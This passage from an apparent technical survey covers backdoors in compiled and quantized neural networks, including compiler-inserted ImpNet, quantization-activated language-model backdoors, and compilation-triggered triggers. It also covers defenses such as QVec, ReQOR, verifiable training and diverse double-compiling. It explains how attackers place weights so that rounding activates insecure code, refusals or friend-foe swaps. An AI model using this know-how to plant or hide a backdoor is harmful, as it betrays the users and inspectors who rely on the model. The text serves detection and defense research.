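But neither team tested a file with a backdoor, and ImpNet's detector uses operations that are missing from NeuroDeX's list, such as testing whether values are equal. The language model might mislabel them, or the reconstruction might fail and require someone to look at the code. The standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal such a mistake. If NeuroDeX left the detector out, the recovered model would still match the compiled one on every clean input and get a perfect score.

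A customer who only wants a safe model would welcome that mistake. Someone who has only the compiled file could extract the weights with a decompiler, rebuild the model from trusted code, as for an architectural backdoor, and compile it with a trusted compiler. So far, this is realistic only for ordinary image models, because Li and colleagues leave language models to future work.

Obfuscation is a more serious obstacle. *Protecting Floating-Point Computation for Deep Neural Network Binaries with Mixed Boolean-Arithmetic Obfuscation* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces a model's simple calculations with complicated ones that give the same result. For whole numbers, for example, x − y equals (x ⊕ y) − 2 · (¬x ∧ y), where ⊕, ¬ and ∧ are operations on individual bits. With x = 5 and y = 3, this is 6 − 2 · 2 = 2. On seven models, BTD recovered 4.5% of operations when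 this method was used, compared with about 37% for an earlier obfuscator.

Hu and colleagues designed this obfuscation for honest developers who want to stop competitors from stealing their models, so a customer can't assume that an obfuscated file is malicious. But an attacker who controls the compiler can also make it obfuscate its output, so customers can't rely on decompilers to expose an attacker who expects them.

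### AI agents as inspectors

AI agents can use tools such as Ghidra by themselves, without a fixed list of operations. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra* (February 2026), Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues tested agents on compiled server programs without function names. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the planted backdoors and pointed to the right place in the file. Across the models tested, agents reported a problem in clean files 28% of the time.

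In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor that the researchers had added to a network program to make it execute any command that arrived in a certain type of message. Claude found the exact function and saw that it ran commands, but decided that this was probably a normal feature and never checked where the commands came from.

False-alarm rates varied considerably between models. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the results page for the same benchmark, reports that one version of GPT-5.2 found 46% of the backdoors with no false alarms, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% but flagged 17% of clean files. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so zero false alarms doesn't establish that a model's false-alarm rate is low.

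Agents have improved greatly since then. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could recognize them from its training data. They compiled these into 262 files with different settings and protections, and set six tasks for each. GPT-6 Astra completed all six for 149 of the 181 files that gave a gradable result, or 82%. It refused many of the others on safety grounds. The rate was 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

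Removing the function names made no difference to Astra, and heavy obfuscation lowered its average score by only 0.1 points out of 6. The same obfuscation lowered Fable's average from 5.33 to 0.32. Spence and colleagues also ran some models without safety restrictions or spending limits. In those runs, Astra completed 88% of the files on a single attempt and 99.2% in at least one of four attempts.

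Some of the tasks resemble a search for a backdoor. Four of the programs are games in which the agent had to trigger hidden behaviors that normal play never reaches. These account for 64 of the 262 files, so Astra must have solved nearly all of them in at least one attempt. Unlike someone inspecting a compiled model, however, Astra knew there was something to find.

Some programs could be too large for AI agents to analyse. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) found that three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, understood two small programs about as well as the best human analysts. The agents read large amounts of code and seldom went back to it, so they needed to fit most of the program in their context window. Among 4,000 real programs, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large for a context window of a million tokens, depending on the type of program. The BERT model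 that Clifford and colleagues examined would probably fit.

These results suggest that "intractable in general" is out of date for a compiled model of moderate size. They aren't conclusive, because all three studies used ordinary software. A server that runs commands from strangers is doing something recognizably dangerous, whereas ImpNet only compares and multiplies numbers, like the rest of the network. However, an inspector who has the model's source code could ask the agent to match every function in the compiled file to an operation in the original model and report any without a match, which is a more precise task than "find a backdoor". In the BERT model, the unmatched functions would have included the three that test for the trigger.

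### What "reliably" means at the insertion point

ImpNet is inserted by the compiler, and Clifford and colleagues argue that detecting it reliably there depends on someone reading the compiler's source code line by line. They explain that automated tools for finding security flaws would miss ImpNet because those tools look for errors such as writing outside the permitted memory. ImpNet's code does something nobody asked for, but it contains no such errors.

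The paper doesn't measure how often human reviewers would find the backdoor, and it acknowledges that people rarely review code this thoroughly. Participants in Langford and colleagues' study missed most architectural backdoors in their brief reviews, and a compiler's source code is far longer than a model's.

Source review is also possible in only one of the three scenarios, the one in which the attacker contributes code to the compiler. Someone who downloads a compiled model may never learn which compiler produced it. Someone who installs a compiler binary can read the published source code and find nothing, because the binary may come from different code. Ken Thompson also showed in 1984 that an infected compiler can reinfect itself when it compiles its own clean source. Having the compiler display its intermediate representations doesn't solve this, since a malicious compiler can display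 a clean version.

"Reliably" can therefore only mean that a careful expert with the right source code could see the backdoor. By that standard, the backdoor may be reliably detectable in the compiled file too. All its operations are there, and ImpNet is protected only by the difficulty of reading machine code, which is less of an obstacle for the best agents of 2026 than it was for a person with Ghidra in 2022. This protection is weaker than that proven for backdoors planted through random numbers, where an inspector who can read everything still cannot detect the backdoor.

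Clifford and colleagues had TVM compile the whole model into machine code to hide the graph, but TVM can also save the graph as a readable file. If it does, an inspector could find their version of ImpNet one stage after its insertion by comparing the graph with the original. An attacker who inserted the backdoor at a lower level could still hide it inside one of the compiled operations.

A customer who still has the uncompiled model can easily remove ImpNet by recompiling it with a trustworthy compiler. Clifford and colleagues advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers that they can't verify. They also urge compiler developers to guard their source code closely, even if that means supporting fewer kinds of hardware. A trustworthy compiler doesn't always prevent backdoors, though. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes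 models that behave normally until an unmodified compiler activates their backdoor.

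## Models that become backdoored when they are quantized or compiled

An attacker can publish a model that behaves cleanly as delivered but has a working backdoor once the customer quantizes or compiles it with unmodified software. Researchers demonstrated this first with quantization and later with compilation.

### How rounding can activate a backdoor

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value that the low-precision format can store. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10.8 and 11.2, which both become 11. Many different sets of original weights therefore have the same quantized version.

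Suppose a network scores a stop sign 7 points higher for "stop" than for "speed limit". A sticker activates ten neurons that are otherwise inactive, and each adds its weight to the "speed limit" score.

| Version of the network | Weight of each neuron | Points the sticker adds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly backdoored | 1.2 | 12 | Speed limit |
| Delivered to the customer | 0.6 | 6 | Stop |
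| Either one after rounding | 1 | 10 | Speed limit |

Rounding errors normally go up about as often as down, so they mostly cancel out. In the delivered network, all ten go up because the attacker chose the weights to make that happen. The attacker first trained an ordinary backdoor into the network, then trained the network to ignore the trigger while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. Quantizing the delivered network therefore produces the same file as quantizing the original backdoored network.

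*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) proves that models that behave differently can become identical when quantized. Testing a model before quantization therefore can't guarantee how its quantized version will behave.

### Image classifiers

An early version of the attack, in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), left traces of the backdoor in the unquantized model. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 9% to 29% before quantization and 96% to 100% after rounding to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicates the effect, with success rates above 90% at 8 bits, and also studies backdoors activated by another kind of compression.

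Ma and colleagues tested their two-step method on nine combinations of dataset and architecture, with a small white square as the trigger. The backdoor left almost no trace in the original models, where the attack success rate was between 0.2% and 1.0%, a rate that ordinary misclassification can explain. The rate rose to between 98.8% and 100% after the models were converted to 8-bit whole numbers with TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running models on phones and small devices. The TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that adjusting the software would not fix the problem, because it comes from the general practice of rounding a model after training.

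The researchers then ran four detectors on the original and quantized models. Neural Cleanse found no backdoor in eight of the nine original models, and in the ninth it flagged the wrong classes. It flagged only four of the nine quantized models, but it also missed some ordinary backdoors in full-precision models, so quantization was not the only reason it missed backdoors. STRIP, which checks inputs as they arrive, distinguished triggered images from clean ones in the quantized model but not in the original.

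The other two detectors failed on the quantized models even with this simple trigger. One of them, the meta-classifier from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, was not trained to handle the output scores of a quantized model, which are restricted to 256 whole numbers. When Ma and colleagues used a trigger that worked only on images from one class, all four detectors missed it in the quantized model too.

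The researchers also explain why customers would usually scan only the original model. Most detectors are built for 32-bit weights, and some need information about the model's internal calculations that a TensorFlow Lite file doesn't readily provide. Running the 8-bit model on an ordinary computer took about six seconds per image, or 83 hours for 50,000 images. A customer who quantizes one model in five ways also has five files to scan. For their own attack, the researchers cut the 83 hours to about two minutes by simulating the 8-bit arithmetic with floating-point numbers, and defenders could do the same.

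### Language models

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, extended the attack to language models. Their quantized models need no trigger in the prompt, because quantization itself activates the bad behavior. Researchers still call these models backdoored, but an inspector can see the behavior by giving the quantized model ordinary prompts.

The table shows how often each behavior occurred. The last column gives the range across one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats.

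| Model and behavior | Before the attack | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-3b writes secure code | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8–7.2% |
| Phi-2 writes secure code | 78.2% | 98.0% | 17.9–22.2% |
| Gemma-2b mentions McDonald's | 0% | 0.1% | 65.9–74.7% |
| Gemma-2b refuses ordinary requests | 0.2% | 0.7% | 25.9–39.1% |

In full precision, the attacked coding models wrote more secure code than the untouched ones, which could attract users who care about security. There was little sign of the attack in general benchmarks. For example, StarCoder-3b scored 24.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before quantization and between 25.2% and 25.7% after it.

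One set of weights worked in all three formats because the attacker kept each weight within the overlap of the three rounding ranges. These formats use simple rounding rules, so anyone can calculate the ranges. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, includes quantization types that adjust the rounding to each model to reduce the total error. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the first attack on such a method. The attack estimates the ranges by comparing weights before and after quantization. Volunteers often upload GGUF versions of other people's models, so an honest volunteer could unknowingly create and distribute the malicious file.

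Dardini and colleagues tested English-to-Ukrainian translation of synthetic military messages. Their attacked models never confused friend and foe at 16-bit precision, but after quantization they swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. Whether the attack survived a quantization method it wasn't designed for depended on the method and the model, not just on the number of bits. Synthetic messages are more uniform than real ones, which may have made the swap easier to learn.

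### Defenses against quantization backdoors

The simplest defense is not to quantize, but in one set of tests full precision took about three and a half times as much memory. A defender who does quantize can try to disrupt the attacker's careful placement of the weights.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantization does this. If noise pushes four of the ten weights in the example below 0.5, they round to 0, the sticker adds only 6 points and the network answers "stop" again. For Phi-2 in the 8-bit format, Egashira and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 raised the share of secure code only from 18.5% to 32.6%, while 0.001 raised it to 97.5%. At 0.01 the code was secure, but the model's score on programming problems had fallen from 43.6% to 13.8%. Ma and colleagues found that as they increased the noise, the attack success rate fell and then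 rose again, because stronger noise undid the training that had hidden the backdoor in the original. A defender who can't test for the attack therefore won't know how much noise to add.

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) introduces QVec, which replaces random noise with a calculated change. QVec measures how much quantization alters each weight, subtracts a fraction of that change from the original weight, and quantizes the result. In the example, rounding raises each weight by 0.4, from 0.6 to 1. Subtracting 30% of that change from 0.6 leaves 0.48, which rounds to 0, so the sticker adds nothing. QVec changes the quantized value only for weights that were already fairly close to a rounding boundary, but it moves those values further from the original weights, which reduces accuracy.

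On one image classifier, QVec cut the attack success rate from 98.2% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 88.8%. Yang and colleagues' procedure chooses the fraction that gives the lowest attack success rate, which a real defender cannot measure because they have no triggered examples. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) fixed the fraction at 30% for every language model they tested. QVec still removed most of the bad behavior, but average MMLU scores fell by 5 to 11 percentage points.

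ReQOR uses the original model, as delivered before quantization, as a reference. The original contains the attacker's weights but behaves well. The defender runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantized model and, at each step, compares the result with what the original weights would have produced from the same input. ReQOR finds the directions in which the two results differ most and adds a small correction that restores the original's result along them. The defender doesn't need to know what the attack does.

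In tests on four language models and three attacks of the kind described above, the fullest version of ReQOR left average attack success rates below 4% in most cases and at 11.3% in the worst. It also raised average MMLU scores by 0.9 to 3.2 points, because it repairs ordinary rounding errors too.

The researchers also tried a different kind of attack, which adds a few extremely large weights. Many quantization formats set the size of their rounding steps by the largest weight in a block. If that weight is 7 and the format has seven steps on each side of zero, the steps are 1 apart. If the attacker adds a weight of 70, the steps are 10 apart and every weight between -5 and 5 becomes 0.

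| Defense | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 63.4% |
| Random noise | 58.7% | 62.0% |
| QVec | 65.6% | 62.3% |
| QuantGuard, which learns when to round up or down | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| ReQOR, small correction | 6.9% | 63.6% |
| ReQOR, full correction | 0.3% | 64.0% |

The older defenses fail here, probably because their changes to the weights are small compared with the stretched steps. In the main tests, the small correction increased memory use by about 3%, while the full one increased it from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes. Seo and colleagues did not test ReQOR against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor that hardly affects the model's calculations on harmless prompts.

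These defenses also depend on trustworthy quantization software. Malicious software can plant a backdoor in a clean model by choosing whether to round each weight up or down, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*.

### Why compiled models give slightly different results

Compilation usually leaves the weights at their original precision, but it can still change the results by reordering additions, because computers round after each one. On a computer that keeps only three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down both times. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

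Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits, so the differences are much smaller, but the order of operations still affects the result. A compiler may change that order by splitting a long sum among several processor cores or by merging two operations into one. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* gives the example of a network that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0, which the compiler shortens to 0.1x + 0.2. The formulas are mathematically equal, but a computer may get slightly different results from them.

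The paper defines three standards for judging whether a compiled classifier is equivalent to the original. M(x) denotes the original's scores for input x, and C(x) denotes the compiled program's scores for the same input.

| Standard | What must match | For which inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | All the scores: M(x) = C(x) | Every possible input |
| Decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | Every possible input |
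| Observable decision equivalence | The class with the highest score | A finite set of test inputs |

Each standard is weaker than the one before. If the original model scores "stop" at 3.1 and the compiled program scores it at 3.1000001, the two are not semantically equivalent, but they give the same answer as long as no other class has a score that close to "stop".

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, for an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip. On 100 test images per classifier, every compiled version's scores differed slightly from the original's, by less than one in a million, but its answers were always the same. The compilers therefore met the observable standard but did not provide semantic equivalence. Testing cannot establish decision equivalence, because there are too many possible images to check.

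### A backdoor that an honest compiler activates

The attacker exploits this gap by training the model so that the compiler's tiny deviations determine its output when the trigger is present and have almost no effect otherwise.

The researchers tested 36 combinations of six image classifiers, the same three compilers and two types of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's class no more often than chance. After compilation, the attack success rate was about 97% in four combinations and at least 99.8% in the other 32. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of clean test images, so a developer who compared them on ordinary data would see nothing wrong. The attack also worked with two other compilers and on two kinds of language classifier.

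Four detectors (Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP) gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models, while they generally gave models with an ordinary backdoor more suspicious scores. This is expected, because the trigger had no effect before compilation. Scanning only the uncompiled model is therefore not enough. The paper does not report how the detectors would have rated the compiled models, so the experiment does not show whether scanning those would work.

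One of the two defenses the paper considers is fine-tuning the model before compilation. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% on two ten-class models, where chance is about 10%, and from 100% to 5% on a 100-class model, where chance is about 1%. The researchers reasonably conclude that fine-tuning alone is insufficient, but such large reductions suggest that the backdoor is fragile. Adding noise to the weights might also disrupt it, though the paper doesn't test this.

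The other defense is to prove mathematically that the compiler preserves the model's behavior. Existing tools of this kind handle only some of a compiler's optimizations and look for errors in its logic. Changing the order of additions isn't a logical error, so a compiler that does this could pass such a check and still activate the backdoor. A useful proof would have to bound the resulting numerical deviations and show that they can't change the model's answers.

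### Natural triggers in popular models

The researchers also looked for similar behavior in models not known to have been attacked. They tested the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft model with about 230 million downloads, and reported "natural triggers" in 31 of them.

To find a trigger, the researchers started with ordinary photographs and used an optimizer to alter each one until the model's two highest scores were almost equal. They then checked whether compilation changed the model's answer. If it did, they replaced the least important pixels with random values for as long as the answer still changed at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels formed the trigger. In one example they could replace 25,373 pixels, which would leave almost half the picture fixed if the image was 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for such models.

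"Backdoor" seems the wrong word for this behavior, because nobody planted it or chose the class that the compiled model outputs. The trigger is also a large part of one specially prepared picture, unlike a sticker that works on any stop sign. Every classifier has inputs on the border between two classes, where the smallest deviation can change the answer. The original model's answer for those inputs is no more trustworthy than the compiled model's. The researchers still found between 88 and 126 natural triggers in each of three models after fine-tuning, which makes sense if such triggers are a general property of classifiers.

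Randomizing pixels should easily break such a close tie, yet compilation reportedly still changed the model's answers when thousands of pixels were randomized. If other researchers confirm this, compilation affects larger regions of possible inputs than a few isolated ties. Someone could use an image whose answer changes after compilation to get past a check that runs on the original model but not on the device, though an ordinary adversarial example would usually be a simpler way to fool the device.

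### Scanning the converted model

In all the planted cases, the attacker changes the weights, but the behavior first appears in the converted file. This qualifies Clifford and colleagues' claim that some backdoors can be reliably detected only where an attacker inserts them. Here the finished weights pass inspection, and a later inspection has a better chance of finding the backdoor. Their map includes a grade for backdoors that are present but detectable only later. Someone who could watch the training would see more, because the attacker trains the trigger in and then trains its effect away.

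The original model may also show signs of the attack. Seo and colleagues found that quantization disturbed the internal calculations of attacked models more than those of clean ones, and that the disturbance was concentrated in fewer directions. But they compared the attacked models with clean versions of the same models, which a customer normally wouldn't have.

Scanning the quantized model can be simple if the bad behavior needs no trigger. Suppose an inspector gives both versions of StarCoder-3b the same 20 programming tasks. At the rates above, the original would write secure code for about 17 of them and the 8-bit version for at most one. But the inspector has to test the behavior that the attack changed, and a model that mistranslates "enemy" would pass a programming test. If the backdoor also needs a trigger, the inspector has to rely on detectors such as Neural Cleanse, despite their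 weaknesses.

Compiled models are harder to scan. Neural Cleanse and MM-BD adjust their inputs using gradients, which compiled programs usually can't supply. Reading the machine code might expose ImpNet but not this kind of backdoor, because the compiler has added no operations and the program matches the original design. Recovering the model with a decompiler and running it in PyTorch might change the order of the additions again and switch the backdoor off. An inspector therefore has to run the compiled program itself, on the hardware the customer will use.

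If one compiled version of a model tests clean, another may still have a working backdoor. In one test, researchers designed a model's backdoor to work with only one combination of compiler and hardware. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip, but no more often than chance with the same compiler on an Intel processor.

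## Verifying the training run, the compiler and the delivered file

A customer who can check how a supplier made a model doesn't have to search the finished file for a trigger. Someone who repeats the training with the same data, code and random numbers should get the same weights. If the supplier secretly added poisoned examples or edited a few neurons, the weights will differ, however well hidden the backdoor is. Similar checks exist for compilation and delivery. All of these checks compare what the supplier did with what it declared, so they don't detect a backdoor in the declared data or code.

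### Recording a training run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed a record that lets a trainer prove how they obtained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, the examples in each batch, and hashes of the data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. A verifier loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps up to the next one, and measures how far the new weights are from the saved ones. Repeating every step would take as much computation as training, so the verifier may check only the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the theory that a forged record contains suspiciously large changes.

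The method was meant for ownership disputes and for training shared among untrusted computers, where the adversary wants credit for work they haven't done. Someone planting a backdoor does all the training work, plus a little more to add the backdoor.

Proof-of-learning also proved easy to forge. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) exploited two weaknesses. The verifier must tolerate small differences, so an attacker can hide false steps among them, and an attacker who knows how the verifier selects intervals can steer the selection. The researchers concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that a successful forgery leaves it unclear which examples the model really learned from. A trainer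 could use such a forgery to hide poisoned data.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the trainer must compute the random seed from hashes of the dataset. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the trainer can choose neither freely. This should block backdoors planted by reordering the examples, as well as those that depend on specially drawn random weights. To allow repeated experiments, the trainer may still add a 32-bit number of their choice, but the roughly four billion possible seeds are probably far too few to find one that matches a backdoor's secret key.

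The verifier then tests each checkpoint for signs that it was trained on the data that supposedly produced it. Language models briefly do unusually well on examples they were just trained on, and the verifier can detect this by testing only 1% of the examples. These tests take 1.3% as much compute as the training. They can reveal that disclosed data was left out of training, but not that undisclosed data was added, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't have.

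To find extra data, the verifier has to repeat suspicious training intervals. This worked when Choi and colleagues secretly added code from GitHub to one interval of a GPT-2 training run. The code made up 5% of the interval's roughly 490 million tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents sufficed. At 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.05% of the interval, a hundredth of the share Choi and colleagues added. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

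### Why honest repetitions differ

A verifier needs tolerance because different chips give different results. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example in 16-bit arithmetic:

65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 − 65,504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. In the reported results, Nvidia's A100 chip returns 0.0020, while its L40S returns 0 because it loses the thousandths beside the huge numbers.

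In training, each such difference feeds into the next step. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia chip, with the same software version and random seed, and the weights drifted further and further apart. *DiFR* (2025), which covers checking the outputs of running models, also lists software versions and the number of requests in a batch as causes of such differences. Deterministic software can remove much of this variation, but only as long as the hardware stays the same.

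### Making training exactly repeatable

Srivastava and colleagues had the trainer compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer. This usually removes the differences between different chips' results. Occasionally, though, two chips' results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If the rounding were to whole numbers, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2 while another got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

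The method gave identical weights on all three chips when training an image classifier with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning a language model with 117 million. It took the trainer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, but the trainer can't predict which ones the auditor will need, so the log for the language model grew by about 20 megabytes per step. A dishonest trainer could manipulate borderline roundings, but could only choose among slight variants of the honest model. Srivastava and colleagues think this is unlikely to be enough to plant a particular backdoor, and leave a full analysis to future work.

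Another approach, used by the company Gensyn's software library RepOps, is to make every chip do the arithmetic in the same order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) combines RepOps with a way to settle disputes. A client pays two providers to run the same training. If their final weights differ, a referee with a small computer finds out who cheated.

Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each provider has saved 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares hashes and finds the first checkpoint on which the providers disagree. The providers repeat the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and then repeat the 20 steps that contain the disagreement. The referee then knows the exact step where they first disagree, and the providers have repeated about 5% of the run. The referee compares their results within that step in the same way to find the one operation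 in dispute, such as a matrix multiplication, which it can compute alone. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but two providers who collude can deliver a model with any backdoor.

Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60% when they trained a billion-weight language model on one A100, so a client using two providers would pay for about 3.2 times the usual computation.

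Gensyn has since trained a whole model this way. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, released with all its pretraining data, its training code and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary processor or graphics chip and should get the same bits. On the full cluster of 48 chips, training was about five times slower than with optimized PyTorch, a larger slowdown than the earlier figure suggested. It would have been slower still if the developers hadn't used 8-bit numbers. The model also performs worse than others of its size, partly because the developers could train it on only a tenth as much data.

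One of those chips would need about two and a half years to replay the whole run. An auditor could instead replay a random 1% of the 80,957 steps. If the trainer had added 250 undisclosed documents to 250 different steps, the auditor would have a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those steps (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). If the trainer had edited a few neurons between two steps, the chance of replaying the affected step would be only 1%. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to share the work. That requires at least one honest auditor for every step, but an auditor who finds a mismatch can easily convince others, who can replay the same step themselves.

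Exact replay would expose undisclosed data, edited weights, a changed order of examples and altered training code, but not poisoned documents in the published dataset. Outsiders can search for those because the dataset is public. RepOps is proprietary, and an auditor who uses it to replay a step would also reproduce any tampering inside it, so the auditor still has to trust Gensyn.

Badash and colleagues' method doesn't slow down the trainer. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and wrote software that reproduces their arithmetic on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' exactly on 100,000 random small matrix multiplications. The auditor only needs to know which chip the trainer used. So far the method covers matrix multiplication, and they leave whole models to future work.

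*TAO* (2025) allows results to differ, but sets a separate limit for each operation, based on the error that rounding could cause and the differences measured on real hardware. These limits are much tighter than one tolerance for hundreds of training steps, and the method works with unmodified software. It probably wouldn't stop the backdoors that an honest compiler activates, because each operation in them deviates only as much as rounding allows.

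Another option is to use a chip, such as Nvidia's H100, that can run a program in a sealed environment and sign a statement of what it ran. The customer then has to trust the manufacturer, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees are lost if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a cryptographic proof, no one has to trust an auditor. The trainer publishes a commitment to the data and weights, which fixes them without revealing them, and then a short proof that running the declared calculation on the data produces the weights. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less without seeing the data, but producing it takes much more computation.

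*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. With 16 images per step, proving one pass through CIFAR-10 would take about a month. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that another system, zkDL, needs only tens of seconds for networks of that size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by proving only the training of an adapter.

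| System | What it proves | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step, 10 million weights | About 15 minutes |
| zkDL | One forward and backward pass, 10 million weights | Tens of seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One step of training an adapter | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | 41 to 59 seconds |

At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps of adapter training takes about two days, which a customer with high security needs might accept. The base model still has to come from a trusted source. Proving a whole pretraining run is impractical. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself. At that rate, the cluster that trained OPEN-1B in four weeks would need more than 700 years to prove the run.

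zkLLMPoT is fast because it proves something else. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves what the committed model scored on them. The times in the table add up separate measurements of the main operations. This stops a trainer from swapping in a different model for the test, but a backdoored model would pass honestly, just as Gu and colleagues' networks passed the customer's accuracy test. Liang and colleagues themselves caution against reading such a proof as a guarantee of safety or provenance.

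A proof that someone trained a model correctly on a secret dataset doesn't rule out poisoned examples in it, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking for them.

### Thompson's compiler

None of this helps with a backdoor added after training. Clifford and colleagues note that proof-of-learning wouldn't help detect ImpNet, a backdoor that the compiler inserts. The customer has to check the compiler, and Ken Thompson explained in 1984 why reading its source code may not be enough.

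In his lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Thompson described changing a C compiler so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change that recognized the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes again. He compiled this version once, installed it, and restored the clean source code. Every compiler that the infected one then built from the clean source was also infected.

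A deep learning compiler such as TVM doesn't compile itself, so it couldn't pass an infection on to its next version in quite this way. But TVM is partly written in C++, and an infected C++ compiler could add ImpNet while compiling it. Clifford and colleagues used a simpler method, changing a Python function that ships with TVM as readable code. A user could have found the change by comparing the file with the official one.

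### Diverse double-compiling

In 2005, David A. Wheeler published a method for exposing Thompson's attack, which he developed further in his 2009 dissertation. To test a suspect compiler's program file (A), the method requires the compiler's published source code (S) and an unrelated compiler for the same language (T).

1. Compile S with A and check that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable.
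2. Compile S with T. The result, B, contains different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave the same.
3. Compile S with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean, then A and B are both translations of the same source code and must produce the same output from the same input, so C is identical to A. If A carries Thompson's changes, C lacks them and the comparison fails. T may be slow or contain other backdoors, as long as it doesn't infect S the way A does. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to detect a deliberately infected Lisp compiler.

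A match proves that the program file corresponds to its source code. Someone still has to read the source code, and the people who wrote and reviewed it have to be trusted.

The same idea applies to model compilers. A customer with a prebuilt copy of TVM could build another from the published source with an unrelated C++ compiler, compile the same model with both copies, and compare the results. If ImpNet were only in the prebuilt copy, the compiled models would differ. But the comparison covers only the model they test, and an infected compiler might not insert the backdoor into that one.

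### Reproducible builds

Checking the compiler's own program file against independently built copies would cover every model it compiles. This requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. Developers have to remove accidental differences such as embedded dates and folder names. Debian, a large collection of free software for Linux, has made most of its packages reproducible. If an attacker tampered with the official build server, independent groups that rebuilt the compiler would get a different file from the official one. If all their files match it, users only have to trust that the groups aren't colluding.

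Deep learning software is difficult to verify by rebuilding it. PyTorch's packages for Nvidia chips depend on Nvidia's closed mathematical libraries, which outsiders can't rebuild. Some compilers also try several versions of an operation on the user's hardware and keep the fastest, so compiling the same model twice can produce different files even without tampering. To get matching files, the developer would have to record the compiler's choices and reuse them.

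Neither reproducible builds nor diverse double-compiling exposes ImpNet if the attacker contributed it to the compiler's source code. Every honest rebuild would contain it.

### Proving that compilation changed nothing

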